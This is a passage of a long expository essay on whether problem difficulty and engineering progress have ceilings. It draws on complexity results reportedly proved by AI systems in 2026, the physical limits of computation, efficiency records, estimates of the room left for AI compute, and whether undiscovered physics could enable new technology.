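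Gwern doubts every step of this argument. Hardness proofs usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and ordinary cases can be much easier. Programmers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. People can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that robots don't need good vision. Small advantages can also add up. Each extra neuron in a brain probably adds less than the one before, but humans, with 113 times as many neurons as cats, have been to the moon.

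These replies count against the claim that hard problems make greater ability useless. They don't show that the levels are endless, and Gwern doesn't think they are, since physics limits how much computation anyone can do. Some of the replies support the view that few levels remain. If a tour is within 0.0474% of the best, no mind can shorten it by more than that. As Gwern points out, a delivery company could beat its rivals by saving the last 1% or 2% of its costs, but much of its gain would come at their expense, and civilisation as a whole would be only slightly richer.

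If P equalled NP and the algorithm proving it were fast in practice, computers could quickly solve a huge range of scheduling, design and proof problems. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argues that people now get most of these benefits by other means, and asks what, apart from breaking codes, anyone could do with P = NP that they can't do today. His argument is good evidence that such an algorithm would be worth less than people once thought, but weaker evidence about the value of advances nobody has described yet.

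Chip design fits both views. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, notes that its optimisation problems remain hard and that designers get by with rules of thumb. But better methods still help, and one cut power use by 30% in some Intel chips. Each new generation of chips also changes the physics of the circuits, so designers need new software, and solving one problem produces another, at least for as long as chips keep changing.

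Approximation also has limits. One problem is to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage unless P equals NP. Ordinary networks may still be easier to divide well than the worst ones.

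Even small cases of a problem can be out of reach, contrary to the objection that finite cases are always manageable. Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved in the 1970s that a circuit able to decide whether any statement of up to 610 symbols in a certain logical language is true would need at least 10¹²⁵ parts. It would not fit in the known universe even if each part were the size of a proton. But a problem like this doesn't support the infinite staircase view either, because no amount of ability would produce a smaller circuit. The steps that matter are problems that someone could solve with the available computation if they had the right idea, and proofs of hardness can't be used to count those.

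### What the results of late 2026 show

In October and November 2026, AI systems settled several old questions about which problems are hard. The answers went in different directions, so they help test how well experts can tell a real step in difficulty from an imaginary one. They are not a fair sample, though, because Fortnow notes that OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, and the rest may be harder in some systematic way.

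One suspected step up in difficulty, from the determinant to the permanent, turned out to be real. In a square grid of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, each is a sum of products, one for every way of choosing one number from each row and column, but half the products in the determinant have minus signs. The minus signs allow a great deal of cancelling. A computer can find the determinant of a 30 × 30 grid in roughly 9,000 multiplications, while the best known methods for the permanent take around a billion steps or more. If the grid uses 1s and 0s to show which workers can do which jobs, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

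In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent is harder to compute than the determinant. VP is roughly the class of formulas that a computer can evaluate with a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP and VNP differ. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that computing an n × n permanent takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant c, and part of the proof uses diagonalisation, as the proof of the hierarchy theorem does.

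This bound grows faster than any power of n, but only slightly. If c were 1 and the logarithm were base 2, it would overtake n³ only when the grid had more than 134 million rows. So the step exists, but its size could be anything from barely more than polynomial to about 2ⁿ, the growth rate of the best known method.

The proof also leaves open whether P equals NP, because it covers only methods that add and multiply, and ordinary computers can also work with the individual digits of numbers. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) raised his confidence from 95% to 96% that P and NP differ. The proof may matter even less for technology, because a fast method from the early 2000s already estimates the permanent as accurately as you like when none of the numbers in the grid are negative.

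A related proof established a limit on how fast matrices, or grids of numbers, can be multiplied using only arithmetic. The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen got this down to about n^2.81 in 1969, and others kept lowering the exponent for decades. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that the exponent stood at 2.371 in August 2026 and fell to 2.25 in October, and that OpenAI proved in November that no method using only arithmetic can go lower. That was less than sixty years after Strassen's result. Methods that work on individual digits might still do better. Lowengrub (2026), in *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof*, explains that this proof and one of the proofs about the permanent share the same geometric ideas.

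In linear programming, by contrast, a suspected obstacle turned out not to exist. Suppose a factory makes several products from limited amounts of steel and labour, and its owner wants the most profitable mix. If every cost and limit is a simple sum, this is a linear program. Mathematicians have known how to solve these in polynomial time since 1979, but the number of arithmetic steps could depend on how many digits the prices had. They did not know whether there was a strongly polynomial method, in which the number of steps depends only on how many products and limits there are. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, reports that OpenAI found one in November. Mathematicians had therefore failed for decades because they were missing an idea, not because the problem was hard. However, companies were already solving linear programs with millions of unknowns, so the discovery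 did not make a new class of practical problems solvable.

On the same day, OpenAI proved that the simplex method, a well-known way to solve linear programs, can be slow. The method treats the possible solutions as a many-sided solid and moves along its edges from corner to corner. The proof shows that on some solids even the shortest path grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this has little practical importance, because the software used in practice does not stick to the edges, and changing the constraints slightly makes the method provably fast. The result is therefore a limit on one method, and another method had already overcome it.

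Some problems also turned out to be easier than almost anyone believed. In 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, you have to set n switches so that they satisfy a list of simple conditions. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, and the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) was that no method could do fundamentally better. OpenAI refuted it in October, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new method tries every setting when there are fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and conditions. It could therefore help only with problems too large for any computer to store.

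The lattice result came closer to a technology in daily use. A lattice is a regular pattern of points, like the corners of the squares on a chessboard but in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the lattice point nearest to a given spot seems to be extremely hard in so many dimensions, and some modern encryption relies on this. Most of these systems keep their keys short by using structured lattices, which have extra symmetry. On 30 November Anthropic published a method that a quantum computer could use to exploit this symmetry. The method's running time grows roughly like n^(log n) for a fixed number of structured blocks, where n is the size of each block. If n is 1,024 and you ignore constants, that is about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for a method that takes 2ⁿ.

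Aaronson initially wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that people could no longer regard these problems as hard for quantum computers. In a later update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), Aaronson explains that the running time also grows exponentially with the number of blocks. The danger to real systems depends on whether someone can remove that exponential growth. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that, at the sizes in use today, the new attack takes vastly more computation than older attacks that are themselves far from feasible.

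Encryption is unusual because its users want a problem to stay hard. They had no proof that problems on structured lattices were hard for quantum computers. Their only evidence was that nobody had found a fast method in years. CIRG, a group of cryptographers, now wants standards bodies to approve more systems that rely on different kinds of problems, so that a single new idea cannot break them all.

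## The limits known physics sets on machines, and how far off they are

A Turing machine has unlimited time and memory, but a real computer needs energy and space, and the known laws of physics limit how much computing a given amount of either allows. A cleverer design could not exceed these limits, though undiscovered laws might change them.

### Heat, speed and memory

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature above absolute zero, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree) and ln 2 is about 0.693. Lloyd (2000) explains why in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Two different states of an isolated system never evolve into the same state, but erasing a bit leaves it at 0 whether it started as 0 or 1. The information about its starting value must therefore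 end up elsewhere, either in another part of the memory or in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat.

At room temperature, about 300 degrees above absolute zero, the limit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, would be enough for 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. Markov notes that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

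Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate takes in two bits and gives out one, so you can't always work out the inputs from the output. A NOT gate loses no information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only steps that lose no information, so in principle there is no minimum amount of heat per calculation. In practice such a computer has to run slowly, and it eventually has to clear its memory.

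Energy also limits speed. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998) that a quantum system needs a time of at least h/4E to change into a state completely distinguishable from its starting state. Here E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level, and h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

The proof is short. A quantum state is a combination of parts with energies E₁, E₂ and so on, in proportions p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. After a time t, the overlap between the new state and the old one is

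S = p₁e^(−iE₁t/ħ) + p₂e^(−iE₂t/ħ) + …

where ħ is h/2π. The two states are completely distinguishable when S is zero. For any x that is not negative, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Put Eₙt/ħ in place of x for each part, and take the average over all the parts. The average of cos x is the real part of S, and the average of sin x is the imaginary part with its sign reversed. Both are zero when S is zero. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t is at least h/4E.

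One joule therefore allows at most 6 × 10³³ changes a second in a system that flips back and forth between two states. For a system that goes through a long series of different states, the maximum is half that.

In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein used an argument about black holes to set a limit on memory. He argued that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. A black hole's entropy, which measures how many different states it could be in, is proportional to its surface area. When a box of data falls in, that area grows by an amount that depends on the box's energy and size. If the box held more than Bekenstein's limit, its fall could remove more entropy from the outside than the black hole gained, which would break the second law of thermodynamics. For a one-kilogram computer in a one-litre sphere,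 the limit is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

Lloyd calculated the physical limits on a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. A kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², which allows up to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd puts the computer's memory at about 10³¹ bits. This is far below Bekenstein's limit because matter and radiation spread through a litre have far fewer possible states than a black hole of that size.

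Lloyd's computer would be a fireball at more than 500 million degrees, with the energy of a 21-megaton bomb. Ordinary computers are much slower, partly because almost all their energy is locked up in the mass of their atoms, and partly because they use billions of electrons to store one bit. Nvidia's H100, a chip for training AI, does about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Even if each of those counted as 10,000 of Lloyd's simpler operations, his computer would be more than 10³¹ times faster. Lloyd adds that we may never get close to these limits, however ingenious we are.

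Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, applies the same rules to everything in the observable universe. The energy of its matter is roughly its density, ρ, times c², times a volume of c³t³, where t is the age of the universe. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total:

ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰ operations

Lloyd's figure for memory is 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can also store information. By a generous estimate, all the computers built by about 2001 had done around 10³¹ operations in total.

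### Computing for ever

The future could last much longer than the past, so a total of 10¹²⁰ operations so far doesn't rule out infinitely many more. In 1979, Dyson proposed a way to do an infinite amount of thinking with a finite amount of energy.

Dyson assumed that a mind depends on how its parts are arranged, not on what they are made of, so it could keep moving into colder bodies. At half the temperature, a mind would think at half the speed and each thought would produce half as much heat, so it would use a quarter of the power. A mind willing to think more slowly could therefore get more thoughts from the same energy by cooling down.

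Cooling alone isn't enough, because the most heat a body can radiate falls with the cube of its temperature, faster than the heat it produces does. Below a certain temperature, a mind that was always awake would warm itself up again. Dyson's solution was for the mind to hibernate, thinking for a while and then sleeping until it had got rid of the heat. It would spend a growing share of its time asleep.

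*Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 1999) calculates when an infinite amount of thinking would use only a finite amount of energy. If the temperature and the share of time awake both fall in proportion to 1/tᵖ, where t is time, the average speed of thought is proportional to 1/t²ᵖ and the average power use to 1/t³ᵖ. Over all future time, total thinking is then infinite if p is at most 1/2, and total energy use is finite if p is more than 1/3. Any p above 1/3 and up to 1/2 meets both conditions.

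If p is 1/2, the mind has as many thoughts between the years 10¹² and 10¹³ as in each later period ten times as long as the one before it. Each period takes only 32% as much energy as the previous one, so the whole endless series takes less than one and a half times as much energy as the first period.

Dyson's scheme depends on being able to get colder without end. Dark energy, the name for whatever is speeding up the expansion of the universe, may prevent that. The simplest theory is that it is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that never changes. If so, distant galaxies will move out of reach, and any civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. There would also be a horizon from beyond which no signal can ever arrive. Like the surface of a black hole, it would give off faint radiation, at a constant temperature of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero.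 The mind Dyson imagined could not cool below that without using energy for refrigeration. Each thought would therefore use at least a fixed amount of energy, and a finite supply would allow only a finite number of thoughts.

Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculate how much computing this would allow. They imagine machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn matter into radiation and beam it home. At most, about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules could ever arrive. Dividing this energy by Landauer's limit at the temperature of the horizon gives a maximum of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits processed over the whole future. Computing power that doubled every 18 months would grow by about that factor in 600 years.

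If this is right, nobody in our part of the universe will solve a problem that needs 10¹³⁰ operations. There would then be a ceiling on the difficulty of the problems any civilisation here could solve, though it could be extremely high.

Krauss and Starkman think that Dyson's scheme would fail in any expanding universe. They argue that the sleeping mind needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break, and that a finite machine has a finite number of energy states, so it can't keep moving to lower ones forever. Freese and Kinney (2002), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, disagree about the energy states. They calculate that if dark energy weakens fast enough, the horizon grows, its radiation cools, and new, lower states keep becoming available. Dyson's scheme could then work even in an accelerating universe, though they call this argument speculative.

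Astronomers don't yet know whether dark energy is weakening. In 2025 a map of nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars, combined with other measurements, suggested it might be. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports further evidence from exploding stars. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard theory either. But another result in 2026 moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy, according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026). Weaker dark energy might not help Dyson anyway, because there is a remote possibility that the expansion will reverse and the universe will collapse (Schilling, *Dark energy could be fading*, 2026).

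Even if the scheme worked, the mind would eventually have to repeat itself, like Bostrom's closed system. Freese and Kinney accept that a finite system can store only a finite number of memories, and that in an accelerating universe it could never collect the material to build more memory.

### How close today's machines are

Most machines have much nearer limits than these. The table compares some recent values, most of them records or near-records, with what physics allows.

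| Machine and measure | Limit | Recent value | Limit divided by recent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optical fibre:** speed of signals | 299,792 km per second | About 299,000 km per second (hollow fibre, 2025) | 1.003 |
| **Electric motor:** efficiency | 100% | 99.13% (ABB, 2025) | 1.01 |
| **Silicon solar cell:** efficiency | 29.4% | 27.8% (LONGi, 2025) | 1.06 |
| **Solar cell of any material:** efficiency in concentrated sunlight | 86.8% | 47.6% (Fraunhofer ISE, 2022) | 1.8 |
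| **Heat pump:** heat delivered per unit of electricity, from air at 7°C to water at 35°C | 11 | About 5 (good models on sale in 2025) | 2.2 |
| **Processor:** arithmetic operations per joule | 3 × 10¹⁹ | About 10¹³ (2025) | 3 million |

The limit for a heat pump is the higher temperature, measured from absolute zero, divided by the difference between the two temperatures. Here that is 308 divided by 28, or 11.

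Both processor figures come from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and gives out 8, so it loses 8 bits. To allow for some losses during the operation, they assume 10 erasures per operation and divide Landauer's limit by 10. A computer that avoided erasing information could do better.

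The first three rows support the view that few levels remain. A perfect motor would save less than 1% of the electricity that ABB's uses. Hydroelectric turbines, power lines and battery chargers also waste little energy. The telegraph cut the time needed to send a message across an ocean from weeks to minutes, and no later invention can make a comparable improvement, because signals already travel at almost the speed of light.

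Motors are also getting more powerful for their weight. In 2025 the British company YASA built a 13.1-kilogram motor with a peak power of 550 kilowatts. A few months later the company got 750 kilowatts from a 12.7-kilogram motor, which is 40% more power per kilogram. Other common processes are still very inefficient. Crushing rock is only about 1% efficient, and a typical field turns about 0.1% of the sunlight that falls on it into food.

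Sometimes a limit applies only to one material. Silicon solar cells have almost reached their maximum efficiency, but in 2025 LONGi put a layer of another crystal, perovskite, on top of silicon and reached an efficiency of nearly 35%. Glass fibre is limited because glass scatters light. In the best glass fibre, only about 4% of the light is left after 100 kilometres. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Southampton described a hollow fibre that carries light through air and keeps about 12% over the same distance.

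Chipmakers have got round limits like these more than once. They print circuits with light, and a standard formula in optics implies that light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres can't make a spot smaller than about 69 nanometres. But according to Markov, manufacturers used this light for chip generations from 45 nanometres down to 14. They calculated how the image would blur and altered the stencil to compensate, sometimes so much that it no longer looked like the circuit. Markov concludes that many known limits on computing are either loose enough for engineers to ignore or based on assumptions that someone can find a way around. The 600-year limit on doubling is a loose one, since chipmakers expected trouble within 10 or 20 years.

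Markov also describes a fairly tight limit on how much you can speed up a long calculation by sharing it among many processors. In t steps, a signal can cross a distance proportional to t, so only about t³ processors can contribute to the answer. Each can do at most t steps of work, which makes t⁴ in total. A calculation that takes one processor 10¹² steps would therefore take roughly 1,000 steps, however many processors you had. If the chips were flat, it would take about 10,000.

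Progress can also stop well short of any fundamental limit. An industry forecast put processors at 10 gigahertz by the 45-nanometre generation, but they ran at 3 or 4, mainly because faster chips got too hot. The distance to a physical limit is the most that performance could improve, and engineers may never cover all of it.

### The room left in AI

Davidson and colleagues estimate how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) AI could still gain in "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for software quality. They consider three ways to increase it.

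They estimate that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude. A person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations. Before OpenAI released GPT-6, they assumed that training it would take 10²⁹ operations. If a computer's operations are as useful as a brain's, software that learned as efficiently as a person would need 100,000 times less computation, which is five orders of magnitude. They then add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, because people spend little of their lives studying and because evolution had to make brains that satisfied biological constraints. The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

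Chips could improve by about two orders of magnitude with today's kind of technology, and by about six if they got close to Landauer's limit. Making more chips could add about five orders of magnitude. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, so their share could grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Capturing all of the sun's output would add another nine orders of magnitude. The total is about 24 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 33 with the whole sun.

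The software estimate is the least certain of these, and the paper's authors call the whole paper a rough note. The chip estimate has a firmer basis and gives some support to the view that few levels remain. In orders of magnitude, computers have already come roughly two-thirds of the way from ENIAC's energy use per operation to Landauer's limit.

However, an improvement of one order of magnitude doesn't necessarily mean reaching a new level. Software that was 13 orders of magnitude better could train today's AI systems with a ten-trillionth of the computation. Whether it could also solve new kinds of problem depends on how ability increases with computation, which these estimates don't cover.

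Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could change the economy, has ceilings built into its equations. Let H be the efficiency of computer hardware, and let g be the rate at which research would improve it if there were no limit. The growth rate in the model is

g × (log Hₘₐₓ − log H) / (log Hₘₐₓ − log H₀)

where H₀ is the efficiency at the start and Hₘₐₓ is the highest possible. The fraction is the share of the original orders of magnitude that still remain. It begins at 1 and shrinks towards zero.

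Suppose six orders of magnitude remain at the start, and each would take five years without a limit. In the model, the first three take about 21 years instead of 15. The first five take 54 years instead of 25, and hardware never quite completes the sixth. The model uses the same equation for software.

GATE also includes a limit on how much computing the Earth can support, because computers give off heat. If all the hardware in the world could do Q operations a year, the usable amount is Q/(1 + Q/C), which can never exceed C. Epoch AI sets C at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year. This assumes computers use as much energy as 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth and do 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, the theoretical maximum for today's type of chip. This limit is a plateau, since a different type of chip, or computers in space, could exceed it.

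These ceilings are assumptions that users can change, so the model is not evidence of where the real ones are. GATE also has a less obvious ceiling, on difficulty, because it contains a fixed set of tasks, the ones people do for a living. Once AI can do all of them, more computation adds more digital workers but no new kinds of work. Epoch AI acknowledges that new tasks could appear, but until someone adds them, the model rests on the assumption that no economically important level of difficulty lies above the human one, which is what the two views disagree about.

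### Cells and atomically precise manufacturing

Living things show that physics allows machines well beyond present engineering. A bacterium a few thousandths of a millimetre long can make a complete copy of itself in about an hour from little more than sugar, salts and water, while no factory can make another factory from raw materials. Inside the bacterium, machines called ribosomes build proteins by joining 10 to 20 small molecules a second in the right order, with few mistakes.

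Machines for atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by putting each atom or small group of atoms in a chosen place. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler described designs in which stiff, diamond-like parts work like an assembly line at a scale of billionths of a metre. If such machines worked as he calculated, they could make very strong materials, compact computers and more machines like themselves.

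The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the "fingers" of such a machine would be made of atoms, so they would be too thick to fit around a single atom and too sticky to let go of it. Drexler replied that ribosomes build molecules precisely without any such fingers. This is a good reply to the claim that molecular manufacturing is impossible, but it is weaker support for Drexler's designs, because ribosomes are soft, work in water and rely on the right molecules drifting into them. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems could become.

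Building a machine with the abilities of a cell would be at least one level above present engineering, since having ten times as many of today's factories would not bring us any closer to it. Designing such machines out of materials that evolution never used might be another level. This is hard to reconcile with Corbet's scenario, in which no leap as large as electricity remains, unless self-copying machines count as a smaller leap. But these levels could also be among the last few.

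### Limited performance and limited difficulty

Physics can limit how well a machine performs without limiting how hard it is to design. A protein, for example, is a chain of units called amino acids, and living things mostly use 20 kinds. A chain of 100 units therefore has 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible sequences. Suppose you wanted to find the best sequence for some purpose by testing them all, and each test took only one operation. A computer made of all the matter in the observable universe, running since the Big Bang, would have tested about one in ten billion of them.

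The performance of the best sequence might still be limited. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, can't work faster than the molecules it acts on can drift into it. Some natural enzymes come close to this limit. Evolution found them after trying only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so the best design, or one nearly as good, can be much easier to find than you'd expect from the number of possibilities.

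Sorting books is a simpler example. You can arrange 100 books in about 10¹⁵⁸ different orders, far more than the number of sequences for the protein, but anyone who knows the alphabet can sort them in a few minutes. A huge number of possibilities makes a problem hard only if there is no pattern to guide the search.

Proteins do have patterns that designers can use. In 2023 a group at the University of Washington used AI to design proteins that attach to chosen targets, and found ones that worked after testing fewer than a hundred designs for each target. As with delivery routes, a good answer is usually enough, but nobody knows how far those proteins are from the best possible. Proving that one was the best would mean ruling out every untested sequence.

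The best cases for the infinite staircase view are therefore designs that have to meet many demands at once and are useless if they fall slightly short. One example would be a protein that blocks every strain of a virus, survives for months in the blood and attaches to nothing else in the body. If such a protein exists, physics limits how tightly it can hold on to the virus, but we can't tell from that limit how much ability it would take to find the protein.

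## Whether undiscovered physics would allow new kinds of engineering

The limits in the last few pages follow from laws that physicists already know. Undiscovered laws might permit machines that nobody can now imagine, much as the laws of electromagnetism did for people living in 1800. There is a serious argument that this will not happen again:

1. Physicists know the laws that govern matter at the energies people can reach.
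2. Any particle or force they have missed must interact with ordinary matter too weakly, or take too much energy to produce, to make a difference there.
3. Engineers can only use effects that they can produce and control.
4. Undiscovered physics will therefore not lead to new kinds of machine.

In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2021) makes the case about laws and particles in detail and draws a similar conclusion about technology. He limits his claim to what he calls the "everyday-life regime", which includes chemistry, biology, sunlight and almost all present technology. He doesn't claim that physics is nearly finished, and dark matter, for example, remains unexplained.

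### Effective field theory

Newton worked out how the planets move without knowing what was inside them. He could treat each planet as a point because its inner structure hardly affects its orbit. *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024) uses this example to introduce effective field theory, a way of describing nature at one scale without knowing what happens at much smaller ones.

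In modern physics, particles are packets of energy in fields that fill all of space, and packets with more energy can reveal finer detail. To build an effective theory, physicists choose a cutoff energy, Λ, and write equations only for processes below it. In the 1970s Kenneth Wilson showed that they can do this without knowing what happens above Λ, where there could be unknown heavy particles or space itself could be grainy. Whatever happens there changes the values of constants that experimenters can measure, such as the electron's mass, and adds corrections that shrink as the energy falls and are normally no larger than about E/Λ for a process with energy E. That is why, as *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) points out, you can describe a cup of tea without a theory of quantum gravity.

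The relevant effective theory is the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model, covering all known particles and every force except gravity, with Einstein's theory of gravity where gravity is fairly weak. Accelerators have tested it in collisions between individual particles at up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts. (An electronvolt, or eV, is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery.) A chemical reaction involves a few electronvolts per particle and a fusion reaction about 18 million. Carroll generously puts the top of the everyday range at 10⁹ eV. With the cutoff Λ at 10¹¹ eV, E/Λ for chemistry at 10 eV is 10/10¹¹, so physics from above the cutoff should change the result by at most about one part in ten billion.

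Physicists have some reason to trust an effective theory even in situations they haven't tested, because it comes with an estimate of the energy at which it stops working. Newton's theory of gravity had no such estimate. It might have failed for strong gravity, weak gravity, high speeds or antimatter, and physicists could find out only by experiment. This difference weakens the objection that physicists have thought they knew the basic laws before and were wrong.

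### Particles and forces that physicists could have missed

The Core Theory could still be incomplete at low energies if it left out a particle or a force. Accelerator experiments make this unlikely because of a property of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry. The equations for an unknown particle bouncing off an electron also describe an electron and its antiparticle colliding and producing the unknown particle. Anything that noticeably affects ordinary matter should therefore turn up in collisions if it is light enough for the accelerator to make.

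Physicists at an accelerator near Geneva tested for undiscovered light particles by measuring how quickly a particle called the Z boson decays. Any light particle that interacts at least as strongly as a neutrino would speed up the decay. The measurement implied 2.984 kinds of neutrino, give or take 0.008, and physicists already knew of three. The result rules out another such particle with a mass below about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV. Neutrinos hardly affect anything. About 10²¹ of them pass through a person in a lifetime, and roughly one hits an atom.

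Heavier particles could exist, but there can't be many nearby, or astronomers would have noticed their gravity. If each had a mass of 10¹² eV, there would be at most one in every three litres of space.

A very light particle might escape detection and still produce a force that adds up to something noticeable, as gravity does. Experimenters look for such forces by measuring the pull between objects made of different materials. At distances of more than a millimetre, any unknown force must be less than a thousandth as strong as gravity. At a thousandth of a millimetre, it could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but would still be only 10⁻²⁷ times as strong as electromagnetism.

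All of this assumes that effective field theory applies. In *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, Weinberg (1996) thinks it very likely, though he does not claim to have proved it, that any quantum theory will look like a field theory at low energy if it obeys relativity there and distant experiments don't affect each other. Carroll mentions one possible exception, a force that depends on how a whole object is arranged. A brain would produce such a force, but a melon containing the same particles would not. He sees little reason to expect one. Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, argues more generally that a proof is only as good as its assumptions, and that nobody can verify that a theory's assumptions are exactly true of the world.

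### Whether engineers could use them

A particle can be too rare to matter in everyday life and still be useful to someone who collects it. Some theories that unify the forces predict magnetic monopoles, particles with only one magnetic pole. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan calculated that such a monopole could make protons decay without being used up. A small supply might therefore turn ordinary matter into energy. Nobody has found a monopole, and the ones in these theories are far too heavy for any accelerator to make. But the limits on unknown particles don't rule them out, so they remain a gap in the argument against new engineering.

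Most undiscovered particles would probably be much less useful. Carroll expects that producing the heavy ones would require accelerators costing billions of dollars, and that they would decay within zeptoseconds. In one zeptosecond, light travels less than a hundredth of the width of an atom. He suggests that the pion, discovered in 1947, was the last discovery in fundamental physics to be used in technology, and that engineers have since relied on cleverer ways of handling particles and forces they already knew. Even quantum computers rely on laws that were known long before anyone built one.

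The neutrino, first detected in 1956, is a partial exception. In 2012 physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, used a beam of neutrinos to send the word "neutrino" through 240 metres of rock. Neutrinos pass through rock easily, but nearly all of them also pass through the detector without being detected, so the experiment needed a powerful accelerator and a detector weighing many tonnes, and the message still arrived at only about one bit every ten seconds.

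There might also be no final theory. *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* (Castellani, 2000) describes the position that physicists can only ever find an endless series of effective theories. Such a series need not lead to endless engineering, because each new theory would concern higher energies than the last and would hardly affect machines that work at lower ones. Those energies might also be out of reach. Hossenfelder notes that testing quantum gravity directly in collisions could take an accelerator the size of the Milky Way.

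### The precedent of nuclear energy

Nuclear energy is the best example of a new area of physics becoming usable. According to *The Central Role of Energy*, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had established by 1903 that radioactive atoms store over a million times more energy than any other source then known on Earth. In 1921 the New Zealand Herald's *Energy in the Atom* reported the physicist Owen Richardson's view that controlling this energy would give people an "illimitable" supply of power. But nobody then knew how to release it on demand.

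In September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting that there was no prospect of getting power from the atom. Nature's report of the meeting, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), describes such hopes as "the merest moonshine". *Advent calendar #23* (2011) defends Rutherford, who was discussing experiments with beams of protons. Atomic nuclei repel protons, and most of the beam misses them, so the experimenters put in much more energy than they got out. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford also knew there might be other methods and played them down because he feared a terrible new weapon.

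The solution was the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. It has no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel it. Nature's report predicted that the neutron would be a powerful tool for research. Later in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if a neutron could make a nucleus release more than one neutron, the reaction would keep itself going. Five years later, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium, and in December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor. A neutron with a fortieth of an electronvolt of energy can set off a reaction that releases about 200 million electronvolts. An effect that involves enormous energies can therefore take very little energy to trigger.

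Rutherford's "moonshine" remark is a good warning against treating the failure of one method as a ceiling. It is weaker evidence that unknown physics will be useful again. In 1903 nobody could explain why radium in a laboratory stayed warm, so the known laws were clearly missing something about ordinary matter. Today's strongest signs of unknown physics come from galaxies, the expansion of the universe and the tiny masses of neutrinos. The neutron was also common in ordinary matter and interacted strongly with nuclei, and the accelerator results rule out another particle like that.

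### Black hole power, wormholes and warp drives

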